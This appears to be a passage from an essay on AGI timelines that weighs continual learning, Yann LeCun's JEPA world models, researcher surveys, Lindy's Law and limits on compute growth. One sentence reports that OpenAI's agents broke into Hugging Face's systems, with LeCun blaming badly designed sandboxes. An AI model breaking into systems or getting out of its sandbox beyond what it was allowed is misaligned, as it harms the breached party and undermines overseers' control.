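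In his reply to Patel in June 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI would learn flexibly on the job by the end of 2028. He reasoned that once AI can automate coding, research will speed up so much that an advance expected in 2032 could arrive within months. He also expected a crude version first, in which a company fine-tunes its model on new workplace data every week and eventually every day.

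His argument depends on AI being able to automate most AI research without learning as people do. One of Byrnes's critics thinks it can, because many improvements to AI require few new concepts and models already have the relevant knowledge of mathematics and engineering. If that is wrong, human researchers will first have to develop continual learning at their usual pace.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel expects AGI in the next decade or two. He notes that companies spend large sums teaching models particular skills, such as using a web browser or Excel. He argues that if models will soon learn such skills on the job, this training is pointless, and if they won't, AGI isn't imminent. But companies might find it cheaper for now to teach a common skill once than to have every copy of a model learn it separately.

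The dilemma is more convincing for knowledge that exists in only one workplace. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's strict definition, an AI would have to beat a very good human bookkeeper at nearly all of the job, and much of the job depends on knowing the firm. If notes and retrieval are good enough for that, AGI doesn't require a model that changes its own weights. If they aren't, Patel's original date of 2032 for learning on the job is just beyond a five-year timeline.

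## Yann LeCun's case for world models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, supports the use of neural networks but objects to the data companies train them on. He argues that intelligence depends on predicting what will happen in the physical world and planning accordingly, and that text carries too little information about that world. He proposed an alternative in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, and left Meta in late 2025 to build it at a new company, AMI Labs.

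In *World Models*, the slides for an April 2026 lecture, LeCun (2026) asks why AI can write code, pass the bar exam and win the International Mathematical Olympiad but can't clear a dinner table, or learn to drive in 20 hours of practice as a 17-year-old can. His answer, which he gave at Davos according to Fortune (2026), is that "language is easy". Text consists of discrete symbols, so a model can give every possible next token a probability, but nobody can list every possible next image from a camera.

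LeCun's list of what language models can't do has become shorter. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides from a January 2024 lecture, he wrote that they were not good at reasoning, planning, mathematics or using tools such as search engines and calculators. In a lecture two years later, he credited AI with olympiad victories. This is a reason to be careful with his predictions about intellectual work. The physical tasks on his list have held up better, and both lectures include clearing the dinner table.

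### The child's data and the model's

LeCun often argues that a four-year-old has taken in more data than an LLM. By that age a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Her optic nerves have about two million fibres, and he assumes that each carries one byte a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

Twenty trillion tokens of three bytes each come to 60 terabytes, about half as much. But the result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the next table shows.

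| Assumptions | Child | Text | Child's data divided by text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 2024: 10 bytes a second per fibre, 10 trillion tokens of 2 bytes | 1,150 TB | 20 TB | 58 |
| 1 byte a second per fibre, 20 trillion tokens of 3 bytes | 115 TB | 60 TB | 1.9 |
| LeCun, 2026: the same, with 30 trillion tokens | 115 TB | 90 TB | 1.3 |
| The same, with DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens of 4 bytes | 115 TB | 132 TB | 0.9 |

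In 2024 LeCun said that a child had seen 50 times more data than the biggest LLMs. He later cut his estimate of the data rate of each nerve fibre to a tenth of the earlier figure, which removed most of the difference. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, a forum post that checked his earlier figures, had already cited a source for the lower rate and added that the real information content was probably orders of magnitude lower still. By July 2026 LeCun was claiming only that the child had seen as much data as the biggest LLMs, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*.

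Bytes are a poor measure in any case, because most of what reaches the eye repeats what reached it a moment earlier. If compressed like an ordinary streamed film, at roughly one gigabyte an hour, the child's four years of visual input would take up about 16 terabytes. LeCun accepts that video is redundant and considers this an advantage. TeamDay's *Yann LeCun on AMI, World Models, and Why LLMs Aren't Enough* explains his view that LLMs need huge numbers of parameters because they memorise isolated facts, whereas the repeated structure in video lets a model learn general rules. That is plausible, but it is an argument about the kind of data, and the number of terabytes doesn't support it.

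People who are blind from birth receive none of the 115 terabytes and grow up just as intelligent, which shows that intelligence doesn't depend on how much data comes through the optic nerve. They still hear, touch things and move around, so their case doesn't show that a mind can develop from text alone.

A large amount of video isn't enough either. V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's former team at Meta released in 2025, was trained on more than a million hours of video, about 60 times as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake. It is still far worse than a four-year-old at handling objects. Children may learn more because they choose what to look at and can push things over to see what happens, or their brains may be better at learning.

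Text also contains knowledge that would be extremely hard to extract from images, such as Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, which a physics student can read in an afternoon. In IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, a researcher named Russell remarks that humanity took tens of thousands of years to get from retinal images to those equations.

Companies can train models on video as well as text, and many already do. LeCun replies that the usual training method, predicting the next piece of data, fails on video.

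### Predicting representations instead of pixels

Suppose a model has to predict the next frame of a video in which a ball balanced on a ridge is equally likely to roll left or right. At each of the two places where the ball might be, the true brightness is 1 or 0 with equal probability. Predicting 0.5 gives an average squared error of 0.25, while predicting 1 or 0 gives 0.5. The model therefore minimizes its error by drawing a half-faded ball on each side. LeCun and two colleagues reported blurry predictions of this kind in 2016.

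Newer video generators avoid the blur by picking one possible future and drawing it in full. LeCun objects that they have to invent every leaf and shadow, although most of these details are unpredictable and don't matter. His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which works like this:

1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the video so far into a list of numbers called a representation.
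2. A second encoder does the same for the next part of the video, or for a part that the first encoder could not see.
3. A predictor receives the first representation, along with any action that someone took, and predicts the second one.
4. Training adjusts the networks to reduce the distance between the predicted representation and the actual one.

The system never has to generate an image, so the encoders can leave out the fluttering leaves and keep the position of the ball. If several futures are possible, the predictor can take an extra input whose value selects one of them.

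The method has an obvious loophole. If both encoders produce the same numbers whatever they see, every prediction is perfect and the system has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse, though it has no connection with the model collapse that synthetic data can cause. The V-JEPA models avoid it through a form of distillation, in which the second encoder is a slowly updated copy of the first and training doesn't adjust it directly. Another method, VICReg, measures how much each number in the representation varies across examples. If its standard deviation is s, training adds a penalty of

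max(0, 1 − s)

A number that never changes has s = 0 and gets the full penalty. A second penalty stops the numbers from duplicating one another. SIGReg, a newer method by LeCun and Randall Balestriero, pushes the representations towards a multidimensional bell curve, which also keeps them spread out.

These methods keep a representation from being empty, but they can't guarantee that it contains the right information. For example, a driver needs to know that a distant cyclist might turn, even though it's hard to predict whether she will. An encoder that treats everything unpredictable as noise could discard that information.

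### Planning by search

A JEPA that takes actions as input can serve as a world model for planning. A robot receives a picture of the goal, say a cup on a plate, and encodes it. It uses the predictor to estimate where many possible sequences of movements would lead, and chooses the one whose final representation is closest to that of the goal. After carrying out the first movement, it takes a new image and plans again. LeCun would add guardrail objectives, which penalize plans that lead to dangerous states. Control engineers have planned with models in this general way since the 1960s, but learning the model from video is new.

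LeCun contrasts this with agents based on LLMs, which he says go straight from a situation to an action without imagining the result. In an interview with Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, he says that LLMs can't really search for an answer, and calls written-out reasoning "a very, very inefficient way" of getting them to approach reasoning. He may well be right about the inefficiency, but GPT-6 Astra did plan with a world model, though in a very simple world, when it wrote code to predict the guards' movements in one ARC-AGI-3 game.

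LeCun's design also shares a weakness that he attributes to LLMs. To plan ten steps ahead, the system feeds each predicted state back into the predictor, so errors can compound, as in his formula for text. Looking again after every movement helps with short tasks. For long ones, he proposes a hierarchy in which a high-level model predicts hours ahead in little detail and lower-level ones predict seconds ahead in more. In an example from his 2024 slides, someone going from an office in New York to Paris decides to fly, so she needs to reach the airport, for which she needs to find a taxi, and so on down to standing up. She doesn't plan the whole trip as millions of muscle movements. V-JEPA 2 had no such hierarchy, but *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), which LeCun co-wrote, demonstrated one on a real robot arm that picked up and placed objects when given only the final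 goal.

### What the robots could do

Assran and colleagues (2025) tested these ideas most directly in *V-JEPA 2*. They pretrained a model on internet video, then trained an action-conditioned version, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video of robot arms moving objects. They used it to control Franka robot arms in two laboratories without collecting any training data there.

With V-JEPA 2-AC, the arms picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a model that learned by imitating robot demonstrations, succeeded in 15% and 10%. V-JEPA 2-AC did worse when the task was just to grasp the box, succeeding in 25% of attempts. Each figure comes from only 20 attempts, so the percentages are imprecise, but the gap between the two models is large.

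The comparison with video generation also supports LeCun's case. Planning with Cosmos, an Nvidia model that predicts video, took about four minutes per movement, compared with 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2-AC. Predicting representations evidently takes much less computation than generating images that the robot doesn't need.

But the tasks were short, and the researchers divided the longer ones into stages themselves. To move a cup, the robot was given three pictures, showing the cup in its gripper, near its destination and in place, which a child clearing a table would not need. The system was also sensitive to the camera's position, which the researchers adjusted by hand until the system worked.

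V-JEPA 2's other results are good but not close to human understanding. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), it scored 77.3% on a test of recognising motions. The correct next action in a kitchen video was among its top five predictions about 40% of the time. LeCun also reports that V-JEPA models can detect physically impossible events. If a ball rolls behind a screen and never comes out, the model's prediction error rises, which serves as a measure of surprise.

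The newest evidence is thinner. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in late May supported JEPA's training target but found current models brittle. According to Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (2026), LeCun and Balestriero claim in a study posted on 29 October that a small model with good training data represents the world better than an LLM 660 times larger. Independent researchers would need to confirm this. Even then, it would show only that a huge LLM can be worse at representing the world, not that the small model could do the LLM's work.

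### Language-model robots and video generators

Knowledge from the web evidently transfers to physical tasks to some extent, for instance by helping a robot recognize a sponge, so text-trained models are not useless outside text. In 2023 Google DeepMind built RT-2 by taking a model trained on web text and images and training it to output robot movements as tokens. RT-2 succeeded in 62% of unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for its predecessor. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence used a similar approach to have robots put away dishes and tidy bedrooms in homes absent from their training data, though not reliably.

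These systems still need many robot demonstrations, and none of them matches a ten-year-old in an unfamiliar kitchen. Similarly, Waymo's taxis carry passengers without a driver, but only in areas the company has prepared for, so LeCun is right that nobody has a car that can drive anywhere.

Other companies have built the generative world models that LeCun rejects. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (2025) turns a written description into a scene that a user can walk through for a few minutes. World Labs' *Atlas*, announced in September 2026, is a single model for text, images, video and 3D scenes that can produce a minute of high-resolution video. World Labs reports that Atlas improves with more training compute and expects this to continue. If so, models that generate pixels have not yet reached the limit LeCun predicts, although a convincing video can still show incorrect physics.

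The choice may be less stark than he suggests. In November 2026, a university in Abu Dhabi released PAN 2, which predicts changes in an internal representation and then reconstructs the video from it. According to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026), this lets people check the predictions against what actually happens. A pure JEPA is harder to check this way because its predictions are lists of numbers.

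### AMI Labs

AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion, the largest seed round in European start-up history, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). The investors include Nvidia, Jeff Bezos and Eric Schmidt. LeCun is executive chairman, and the chief executive is Alex LeBrun, who co-founded the medical software company Nabla, AMI's first partner. The company plans to work on industrial process control, robotics, wearable devices and health care, where sensors produce far more data than people write down. In his slides, LeCun cites the Airbus A380, which has about 25,000 sensors.

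AMI's results so far are small compared with the funding it has raised. Meta developed V-JEPA 2 before AMI existed. The April slides also present LeWorldModel, a small JEPA that uses SIGReg and can plan, but this is a research result. In September 2026 the co-founder Michael Rabbat said that AMI was still researching and building, and gave no product plans or dates, according to Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*. The encyclopedia article *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs* puts a saleable product about five years away. The funding shows that investors take LeCun seriously, but it isn't evidence that his method will scale.

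### AGI without physical skill

LeCun thinks the term AGI makes no sense, because human intelligence is itself highly specialised. He defines intelligence as the ability to do new tasks with little or no training, which is close to Chollet's definition. But forecasts use other definitions, and his objection affects some of them much more than others.

Metaculus requires a robot that can assemble a model car, so weak physical skills would delay its date. The Forecasting Research Institute counts only occupations that are mainly non-physical. A system that couldn't pick up a cup could still qualify if it understood the physical world well enough for office work. Some office work requires a lot of this understanding. A mechanical engineer has to foresee how a bracket will bend, and an insurance assessor has to judge from photographs whether a collision could have caused the damage. Since the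 Institute's definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation, a system that failed only at mechanical engineering wouldn't qualify. Models can partly compensate for poor physical understanding by running simulation software, as human engineers do.

Plenty of difficult work needs no physical understanding. According to Zvi, in *AI #196*, Claude helped to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, and Anthropic has since used it to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of code to 76,000. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were "doing exactly what they’ve been asked to do" and that their sandboxes were badly designed. He may be right about who was to blame, but the break-in still took skill, and the agents were built on LLMs.

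The AI Futures Project's early dates depend on automating coding and AI research, and neither requires a robot or much knowledge of how objects move. LeCun's argument would count against those dates only if LLMs also could not plan and solve new problems in purely intellectual work, and his record is weakest on that point. At a conference in June 2026, he conceded that building better language models could be one path forward, though he called it "kind of a slow way".

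## From needing a new paradigm to expecting a late date

Continual learning and world models are two candidates for an idea that present AI lacks. Many researchers agree that something is missing, and sceptics often cite a survey that AAAI (2025), the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2025. In it, 76% of respondents held that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, as O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) recount in *What are AI researchers worried about?*

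The need for a new paradigm implies that AGI must be decades away only if the missing idea is also hard to find or slow to put into practice, and the survey result concerns neither.

### What the AAAI survey measured

The survey accompanied a report that 24 researchers wrote between summer 2024 and spring 2025. It had 475 respondents, about a fifth of them students. Two-thirds worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and just over half were in North America.

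Respondents could skip topics. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other physical AI. If the questions on AGI drew a similar share, the 76% is based on answers from roughly 150 to 260 people. They also answered before the ARC-AGI-3 results and the mathematical proofs of 2026, so the figure is a poor guide to what researchers think now.

Even a perfect survey with this question would not show when respondents expected AGI. Someone who expected the missing idea in 2027 and someone who expected it in 2100 would both have answered "unlikely". Fortune (2025) nevertheless contrasted the result with Dario Amodei's remark that AGI could come as early as 2026, and took the result as support for LeCun's view that scaling up LLMs won't produce human-level AI. The survey question covered all current approaches, not just LLMs.

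Some of what the respondents thought was missing has since arrived, at least in part. In the section on reasoning, 62% estimated that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. Companies now routinely give models code interpreters and proof checkers, though nobody can say what percentage of a system these tools make up. The Decoder reports that the panel also found current systems weak at long-term planning, continual learning, episodic memory and causal reasoning. Planning has since improved a great deal, judging by METR's time horizons, while continual learning has improved much less.

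No newer survey seems to have repeated the question. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 AI researchers, but they did so in June and July 2024. Tech Brew (2025) reports that in what appears to be the same survey, 51% of respondents said AI research would inevitably lead to AGI, and 24% disagreed. That question didn't mention a date either. The two surveys are easy to reconcile if many researchers expect AGI to come from ideas nobody has had yet.

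A more recent survey, described by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, found that more than half of researchers favour slowing or stopping frontier development. This suggests that many of them do not think AI has stalled, although they may instead be worried about existing systems.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to surveys that ask researchers for predictions, because such surveys treat researchers as having privileged access to the future and hide how much they disagree. They prefer the AAAI survey, which asked scientists to reflect on their own field. But saying whether scaling will produce AGI is also a prediction, so the objection applies to the 76% figure too.

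### How new the paradigm must be

The blogger Scott Alexander attacked the step from "new paradigm" to "far off" in May 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He accepts for the sake of argument that LLMs can't become AGI and asks how different from them AGI would have to be. He treats past advances as branches of an evolutionary tree:

- neural networks in the 1950s
- the multi-layer perceptron, a network with several layers, in 1967
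- modern deep learning in 2010
- the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs, in 2017
- chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022
- long reasoning at answer time in 2024

He argues that AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one. LeCun would keep deep learning but take a different path from LLMs. Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else. So even the best-known critics want to replace only the later approaches built on deep learning.

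Alexander uses Lindy's Law to estimate how long another such advance would take. The law holds that a process will on average continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recommends it as the default for people who know nothing about how a process works. For example, a visitor who reads that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago shouldn't expect an eruption this afternoon.

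A common version of the rule says that if T years have passed since the last advance, the chance of another within t years is

t/(T + t)

This reproduces the figures that Alexander gives for the transformer and deep learning. The other rows apply the same formula to his list.

| Another advance as big as | Years since, in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
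| Reasoning at answer time | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback | 4 | 16 months | 4 years | 12 years |
| The transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| The multi-layer perceptron | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

Alexander emphasises the 25% column. If AGI needs an idea as big as the transformer or deep learning, there is still a one in four chance that someone will find it within three to five years. He rightly considers that too soon to ignore, but the same formula also gives a one in four chance that the wait for another transformer will exceed 27 years. The formula therefore refutes a confident late date but gives little support to a confident early one.

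The estimate also depends on which advances Alexander lists. He leaves out backpropagation, which became popular in 1986 as a way to train networks with several layers, and includes two advances from the past four years that may look minor by 2040. More seriously, the next big advance may not be the one AGI needs. The transformer was a huge improvement but did nothing for continual learning. If only half of such advances would supply the missing piece, the chance of getting it within three years is roughly 13%, not 25%.

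Alexander thinks Lindy's Law is, if anything, too pessimistic. The number of AI researchers has grown very fast, which should offset ideas getting harder to find. He also expects companies to adopt a new idea quickly. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but most of that time went into scaling up, and the data centres now exist.

His last argument is the most doubtful. If scaling stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try proposals they already have, and then progress to resume from where LLMs stopped, at the same rate. That requires one of the existing proposals to be good enough. LeCun published his proposal in 2022, and four years later its best-known results are robots that can move a cup. A new method may also start well behind LLMs at most tasks and need years to catch up.

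### Whether reasoning models were a new paradigm

If the reasoning models of 2024 were a new paradigm, they are a useful test of how long one takes. Alexander counts them as a landmark. "AGI, ASI, A*I", a blog post about whether AGI needs more ideas, lists reasoning models and tool use among the major advances since GPT-4, when some researchers already felt that something more was needed. The jump in ARC-AGI-1 scores from GPT-4o to o3 in only seven months also suggests a real break from earlier models.

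However, a reasoning model is still a pretrained transformer, and reinforcement learning is decades older than LLMs. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on how AI might surpass human level, describes today's paradigm as pretraining plus post-training, inference-time compute and scaffolding. By this description, o3 belongs to the same paradigm as GPT-4.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting research, says optimists expect AGI to come from scaling the current paradigm "with incremental architectural improvements along the way". So the two camps disagree partly about how big an improvement must be to count as a new paradigm, and AAAI's respondents had to decide that for themselves.

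Whether or not reasoning models count as a new paradigm, they weaken the inference from needing one to expecting a late date. If they do count, needing another might add little delay, since OpenAI went from o1, its first reasoning model, to o3's ARC result in about three months. If they don't, "current approaches" can change enough to solve problems that earlier models couldn't, so the claim that scaling those approaches will fail means less.

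But reasoning was unusually easy to add, because companies could start from models they had already trained and sell the result through the same products. Continual learning would be harder to add, because companies have practical reasons for freezing the weights.

### Why the missing idea could take decades

Some researchers who work with LLMs every day expect a longer wait. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was still about a decade away. He thought the remaining problems, including continual learning, were solvable but hard. A decade is late only by Silicon Valley's standards, and he based the estimate on long experience rather than a calculation.

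Ilya Sutskever divides recent AI history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He says it is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers", according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. The article finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. It describes the scepticism as a hunch about human intelligence, but one strong enough that several leading researchers have left frontier companies to build something else.

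Research can take decades, even after someone has the right idea. Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, a simple neural network that learned from experience, in the late 1950s. The New York Times called it the embryo of a computer that would walk, talk and be conscious. By the time Rosenblatt died in 1971, most of the field had turned to hand-written rules, and neural networks didn't take over until the 2010s. Slow computers and a lack of data caused much of that delay, and they would hold back a new idea much less today.

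Sam Altman also said, in March 2026, that he would bet researchers could find a new architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM, an older type of network for text. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, called this a significant retreat from Altman's claim 14 months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. That is partly fair, but Altman was urging people to use AI to look for the breakthrough, and he evidently didn't think it was far off. Sceptics could reply that LSTMs date from 1997 and the transformer from 2017, so the last improvement of this size took 20 years.

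*From AGI to ASI* takes the most cautious view. It argues that forecasts extending beyond a new paradigm are "quite vacuous", because nobody knows what the paradigm would be or how much data, computing power and energy it would need. If so, that applies to forecasts of 2060 as much as to forecasts of 2028. Ignorance is a reason to spread the probability over many years, which leaves less for the next five but doesn't rule them out.

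### Limits on computing growth

Scaling could also disappoint because companies can't keep doing it. Ord expects AI progress to slow appreciably from 2027 as computing power becomes harder to add.

Training compute now grows fivefold a year, and a rough calculation shows why that can't last long. Some of the growth comes from better chips, but most comes from higher spending. Suppose a dollar buys 40% more computing each year and the largest training run now costs $1 billion. To sustain fivefold growth, a company would have to multiply its spending by almost 3.6 every year. The largest run would cost about $46 billion after three years and $580 billion after five.

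At some point money, chips or electricity will run short. If spending then stayed flat, compute would grow only as fast as chips improved. A tenfold increase, which takes 17 months at the present rate, would take nearly seven years.

Investors may lose patience before then. Stanford's AI100 project, a hundred-year study of AI, concluded in November 2026 that AI "is not yet paying its way" and that scaling is hitting limits, according to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026). But if revenue catches up, spending can grow for longer.

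Slower growth in compute would hurt the LLM-only route to AGI most. If AGI didn't arrive while compute was growing fast, each later year of scaling would add less and have a smaller chance of producing it. The effect on a new paradigm is less clear. Researchers would have less computing power for experiments than they hoped, but companies would have more reason to fund alternatives. Alexander thinks companies won't risk new paradigms while scaling still works, though some already divide their efforts. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said about half of its effort goes into scaling, according to *AGI, ASI, A*I*.

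A better learning method might not need more computing power. If Greenblatt's estimate of the brain's computation is right, existing data centres would be more than large enough for a method as efficient as human learning.

### AI that looks for the missing idea

People with short timelines most often reply that AI itself will soon do the research. Kokotajlo has argued that an advance otherwise due in 2032 could then arrive within months. The best evidence is METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI.

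Research that becomes twice as fast doesn't necessarily keep accelerating. Suppose each advance takes 50% more research effort than the one before. If an advance makes research 20% faster, the next one takes 1.5/1.2, or 1.25 times as long, and progress slows down. The time between advances shrinks only if each one speeds up research by more than 50%. Doubling the speed of research once halves the wait for a missing idea, but cutting that wait from decades to months takes repeated doublings.

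AI research shows little sign so far of sustaining itself without people. OpenAI's agents still fail at most real research tasks that take a few hours, and METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that models designed. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research could go at most five times as fast.

Finding the missing idea may depend mainly on the part of research that people still do. AI is already good at running experiments and writing code, but finding a new paradigm also requires judging which strange proposal deserves a year of work. Researchers can test a new learning method with fairly little compute by training a small model. However, success in a small model only weakly predicts success in a large one, and researchers have yet to show that the new methods for continual learning work at frontier scale.

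### One missing idea or three

A simple model shows how much these disagreements matter. Suppose that scaling alone will fail, that AGI needs one new idea, that researchers have a 10% chance of finding it each year, and that it then takes three years to scale up. To have AGI within ten years, they must find the idea in the first seven. The chance of that is

1 − 0.9^7 = 52%

If AGI needs three independent ideas, and researchers look for all of them at once, the chance of finding all three is 0.52^3, or 14%. The next table varies the assumptions, none of which comes from data.

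| Yearly chance per idea | Years to scale up | One idea, within 5 years | One idea, within 10 years | Three ideas, within 5 years | Three ideas, within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 19% | 52% | 0.7% | 14% |
| 5% | 3 | 10% | 30% | 0.1% | 3% |
| 20% | 3 | 36% | 79% | 5% | 49% |
| 10% | 1 | 34% | 61% | 4% | 23% |
| 20% | 1 | 59% | 87% | 21% | 65% |

The number of missing ideas has the largest effect on the first row, and it is also the factor researchers know least about. People often discover a second idea is missing only after finding the first. The time needed to scale up matters mostly for early dates. If one idea is missing, cutting that time from three years to one raises the five-year chance from 19% to 34%, but the ten-year chance only from 52% to 61%.

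The 14% also depends heavily on the assumption that the three ideas are independent. If researchers could start looking for each idea only after finding the previous one, the chance would drop to about 3%. If a single breakthrough supplied all three, it would be 52% again. The ideas may also be similarly hard to find. Suppose the problems are equally likely to be easy, with a 20% yearly chance for each idea, or hard, with a 2% chance. The ten-year chance for one idea is then 54%, slightly higher than before, but the chance for all three is 36%, because if the first idea is easy to find, the others probably are too.

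Alexander's version of Lindy's Law gives similar results for a single idea. With three years to scale up, the chance of AGI within ten years is 44% if it needs another advance as big as the transformer, and 30% if it needs one as big as deep learning. Within five years, the chances are 18% and 11%.

So far the model assumes that scaling alone will certainly fail, which few forecasters believe. Take someone who is 75% sure that AGI needs one new idea, and who expects scaling to produce AGI within five years if it doesn't. On the first row's assumptions, her chance of AGI within five years is 25% + 0.75 × 19%, or 39%. Nearly two-thirds of that comes from the possibility that no new idea is necessary. If she were instead 75% sure that AGI needs three new ideas, her five-year chance would fall to just under 26%, almost all of it from scaling.
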